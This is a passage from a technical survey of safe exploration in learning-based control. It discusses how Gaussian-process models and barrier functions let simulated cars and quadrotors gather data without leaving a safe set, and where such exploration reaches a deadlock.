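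The experiments used even faster sampling. Capone and colleagues simulated the same kind of cruise control as Castañeda and colleagues, but without a nominal model, and used ten initial data points only to fit the kernel. With a Δt of 0.00001 seconds, the car explored frequently for about six seconds and then had enough data for the filter to work without further tests. It stayed safe for all 100 seconds. A simulated quadrotor with two barrier functions, one for its altitude and one for its velocity and orientation, needed about two seconds of exploration. It then hovered in place for the rest of the run, which was safe but is little evidence of how well it could have done a task.

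A real controller could hardly keep up. Castañeda and colleagues' cone program took 7.4 milliseconds per solve on a laptop, 740 times as long as Δt, but a simulation can pause until the computation finishes. Capone and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from different starting states at each of several sampling rates. Failures occurred at low sampling rates, as the theory predicts, but they were less frequent than when the controller explored with random actions. The choice of test therefore matters most for a robot that cannot measure quickly.

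When the controller has a single input to set, it explores only with full throttle or full braking. This is because the upper bound is a straight line plus a curve shaped like a V with a rounded tip, so its highest value always lies at one end of the permitted range. Capone and colleagues argue that these actions should be acceptable because they are the safest ones under an optimistic reading of the model. They may be the safest in terms of h, but h doesn't measure gearbox wear or passenger comfort. The quadrotor test also had generous actuator limits, with a thrust acceleration of up to 15,000, which is about 1,500 times gravity if the units are metres per second squared.

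The method also assumes a valid h, even though the system's dynamics may be completely unknown. For the braking car, a designer has to know how strong the brakes are to write down h. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller set that is easy to control and enlarging it as data arrive.

### Growing the region from its edge

An agent can often avoid a deadlock by exploring outwards from what it knows. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) applies this idea to a quadrotor, which samples uncertain states inside the region that its barrier certificate covers. These samples reduce the GP's uncertainty around those states, so the certified region can grow. The method chooses its samples adaptively to save computation and updates the GP recursively during simulated flight.

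The car on the slope shows how such growth works. At the filter's speed limit, the gap shrinks by 0.2h minus the difference between the true residual and its lower bound. The true residual is −2 metres and, with no data, its lower bound is −4 metres. The difference is therefore 2 metres, and the car stops closing in when 0.2h = 2, at a gap of 20 metres. Smaller gaps would also be safe, but a car that never updated its model would stay at 20 metres.

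If the car measures the residual once at 20 metres, the margin shrinks there and, to a lesser extent, at nearby gaps. The car can then approach to about 17.8 metres and measure again. If its measurements at each stop are almost perfect, each round reduces h by about a fifth. With the multiplier of 13.1 that followed from a norm bound of 10, each round would reduce h by only about one part in 27, so a larger multiplier slows exploration here but doesn't stop it.

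This works only if the residual is similar in neighbouring states. If the slipstream's effect began gradually, it would slow the car's progress, because each new measurement would lower the predicted residual a little further. If the effect began abruptly, the kernel would be wrong, and the car could enter the slipstream with too small a margin.

Much of the theory of safe exploration solves a related but different problem. Capone and colleagues describe methods for finite state spaces where the agent knows the dynamics but not which states and actions are safe. The agent uses a lower bound on safety to decide what it may do and an upper bound on reward to decide what to try. SafeOpt, similarly, tests settings for a whole trial. Proofs about these methods do not show that some action will satisfy a per-step barrier condition when the dynamics are unknown. Castañeda and colleagues and Capone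 and colleagues prove this under their own assumptions.

### Collecting the data before training

Zhao and colleagues, in their work on safety indices with GP models, choose the data before the agent starts to learn. Their safety index is φ = d_min − d − kḋ, a simpler form of the one that Wei and Liu search for, with d again the distance to an obstacle and k a positive constant. They build the model and the index together:

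1. They lay a grid over the state space.
2. For every grid state, they try actions until they find one that raises ḋ by more than half of what the actuators can achieve even in the least favourable state. They record that transition.
3. They fit the GP to these transitions and check whether the grid is fine enough. If it isn't, they halve the step size and start again.
4. They choose k large enough for every state to have a permitted action.

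Suppose the car's brakes can raise ḋ by at least 0.8 metres per second per time step in any state. The recorded action must then raise it by more than 0.4. The data set therefore contains an effective braking action for each part of the state space, which a reward-driven learner's data tends to lack. By the theorem, under these conditions every state, including those between the grid points, has a permitted action within the actuator limits with probability 1 − δ.

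A finer grid can make the check in step 3 harder to satisfy, because the check's allowance for uncertainty between grid states contains the step size multiplied by the number of grid states. For a robot arm with four state variables, one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, halving the step multiplies the number of states by about 16, so the product grows about eightfold. Repeated halving may therefore never make the check pass.

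Zhao and colleagues also assume noise-free data and known Lipschitz constants, and their final theorem bounds the probability of leaving the safe set in one step, not over a whole run. The greatest practical difficulty is collecting the data for the grid. To record a braking action one metre from a wall at high speed, someone has to put the robot in that state and try actions until one works. This is easy in a simulator or on a test rig with a soft wall, but an agent already working in a kitchen or on a road cannot do it.

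Recorded data from other sources have the same advantage if they contain the right actions. The offline training used by Narava and colleagues can prevent a deadlock only where the recorded transitions include the corrections that the filter will later need. If the data contain only smooth running, even a million transitions would leave the effect of a sudden stop uncertain.

Simulated experience from the learned model cannot replace such measurements. It can speed up policy training, as it did for Emam and colleagues, but each simulated transition is computed from the model's existing predictions. If the learner added 1,000 simulated braking manoeuvres to its GP as though they were measurements, σ_g would shrink and the filter would permit braking at the edge. The simulated data would add no information about the brakes, so the margin would no longer cover the error.

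### Where exploration has to stop

No algorithm can safely escape some deadlocks. Suppose two possible systems behave identically throughout the region of states and actions that the agent has certified, but outside it one is harmless and the other crashes. No permitted measurement can distinguish them, so an agent that must be safe in both can never leave the region, even if the real system is the harmless one. Expanding the region from its edge works only because a kernel, a Lipschitz constant or some other assumption rules out a sudden change just beyond the last measurement.

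A safe set can also consist of separate pieces. If the robot's motion and h are both continuous, the robot cannot move between pieces without passing through states where h is negative. A barrier condition that holds at all times therefore keeps the robot in the piece where it started, even if the robot's model is perfect. Data from the other pieces have to come from a separate run that starts there, or from a person who moves the robot across.

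The start of learning is the other hard case. At the edge of the safe set, with a drift of −1 and an action whose effect could be either +1 or −1, any first action u lowers h at a rate of 1 + |u| in one of the two systems, so no first action is safe in both. Further inside the set, the agent can make mistakes and stay safe, as the method of Capone and colleagues shows, but only as many as the remaining distance allows. A car 20 metres from the edge of its safe set and approaching it at 20 metres per second has one second to run all its tests and stop.

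A very cautious margin can create this problem even where the system is far from danger. For a single data point, the uniform bound gave a multiplier of at least 123. With that multiplier, the margin for doing nothing in the example would be more than 60, so at h = 2.5 the filter would forbid every action, including the test push of 1 that would have resolved the deadlock. The engineer then has to bring in knowledge from outside the learning process, such as a better nominal model, a safe starting policy like the one CRABS needs, or measurements made under supervision.
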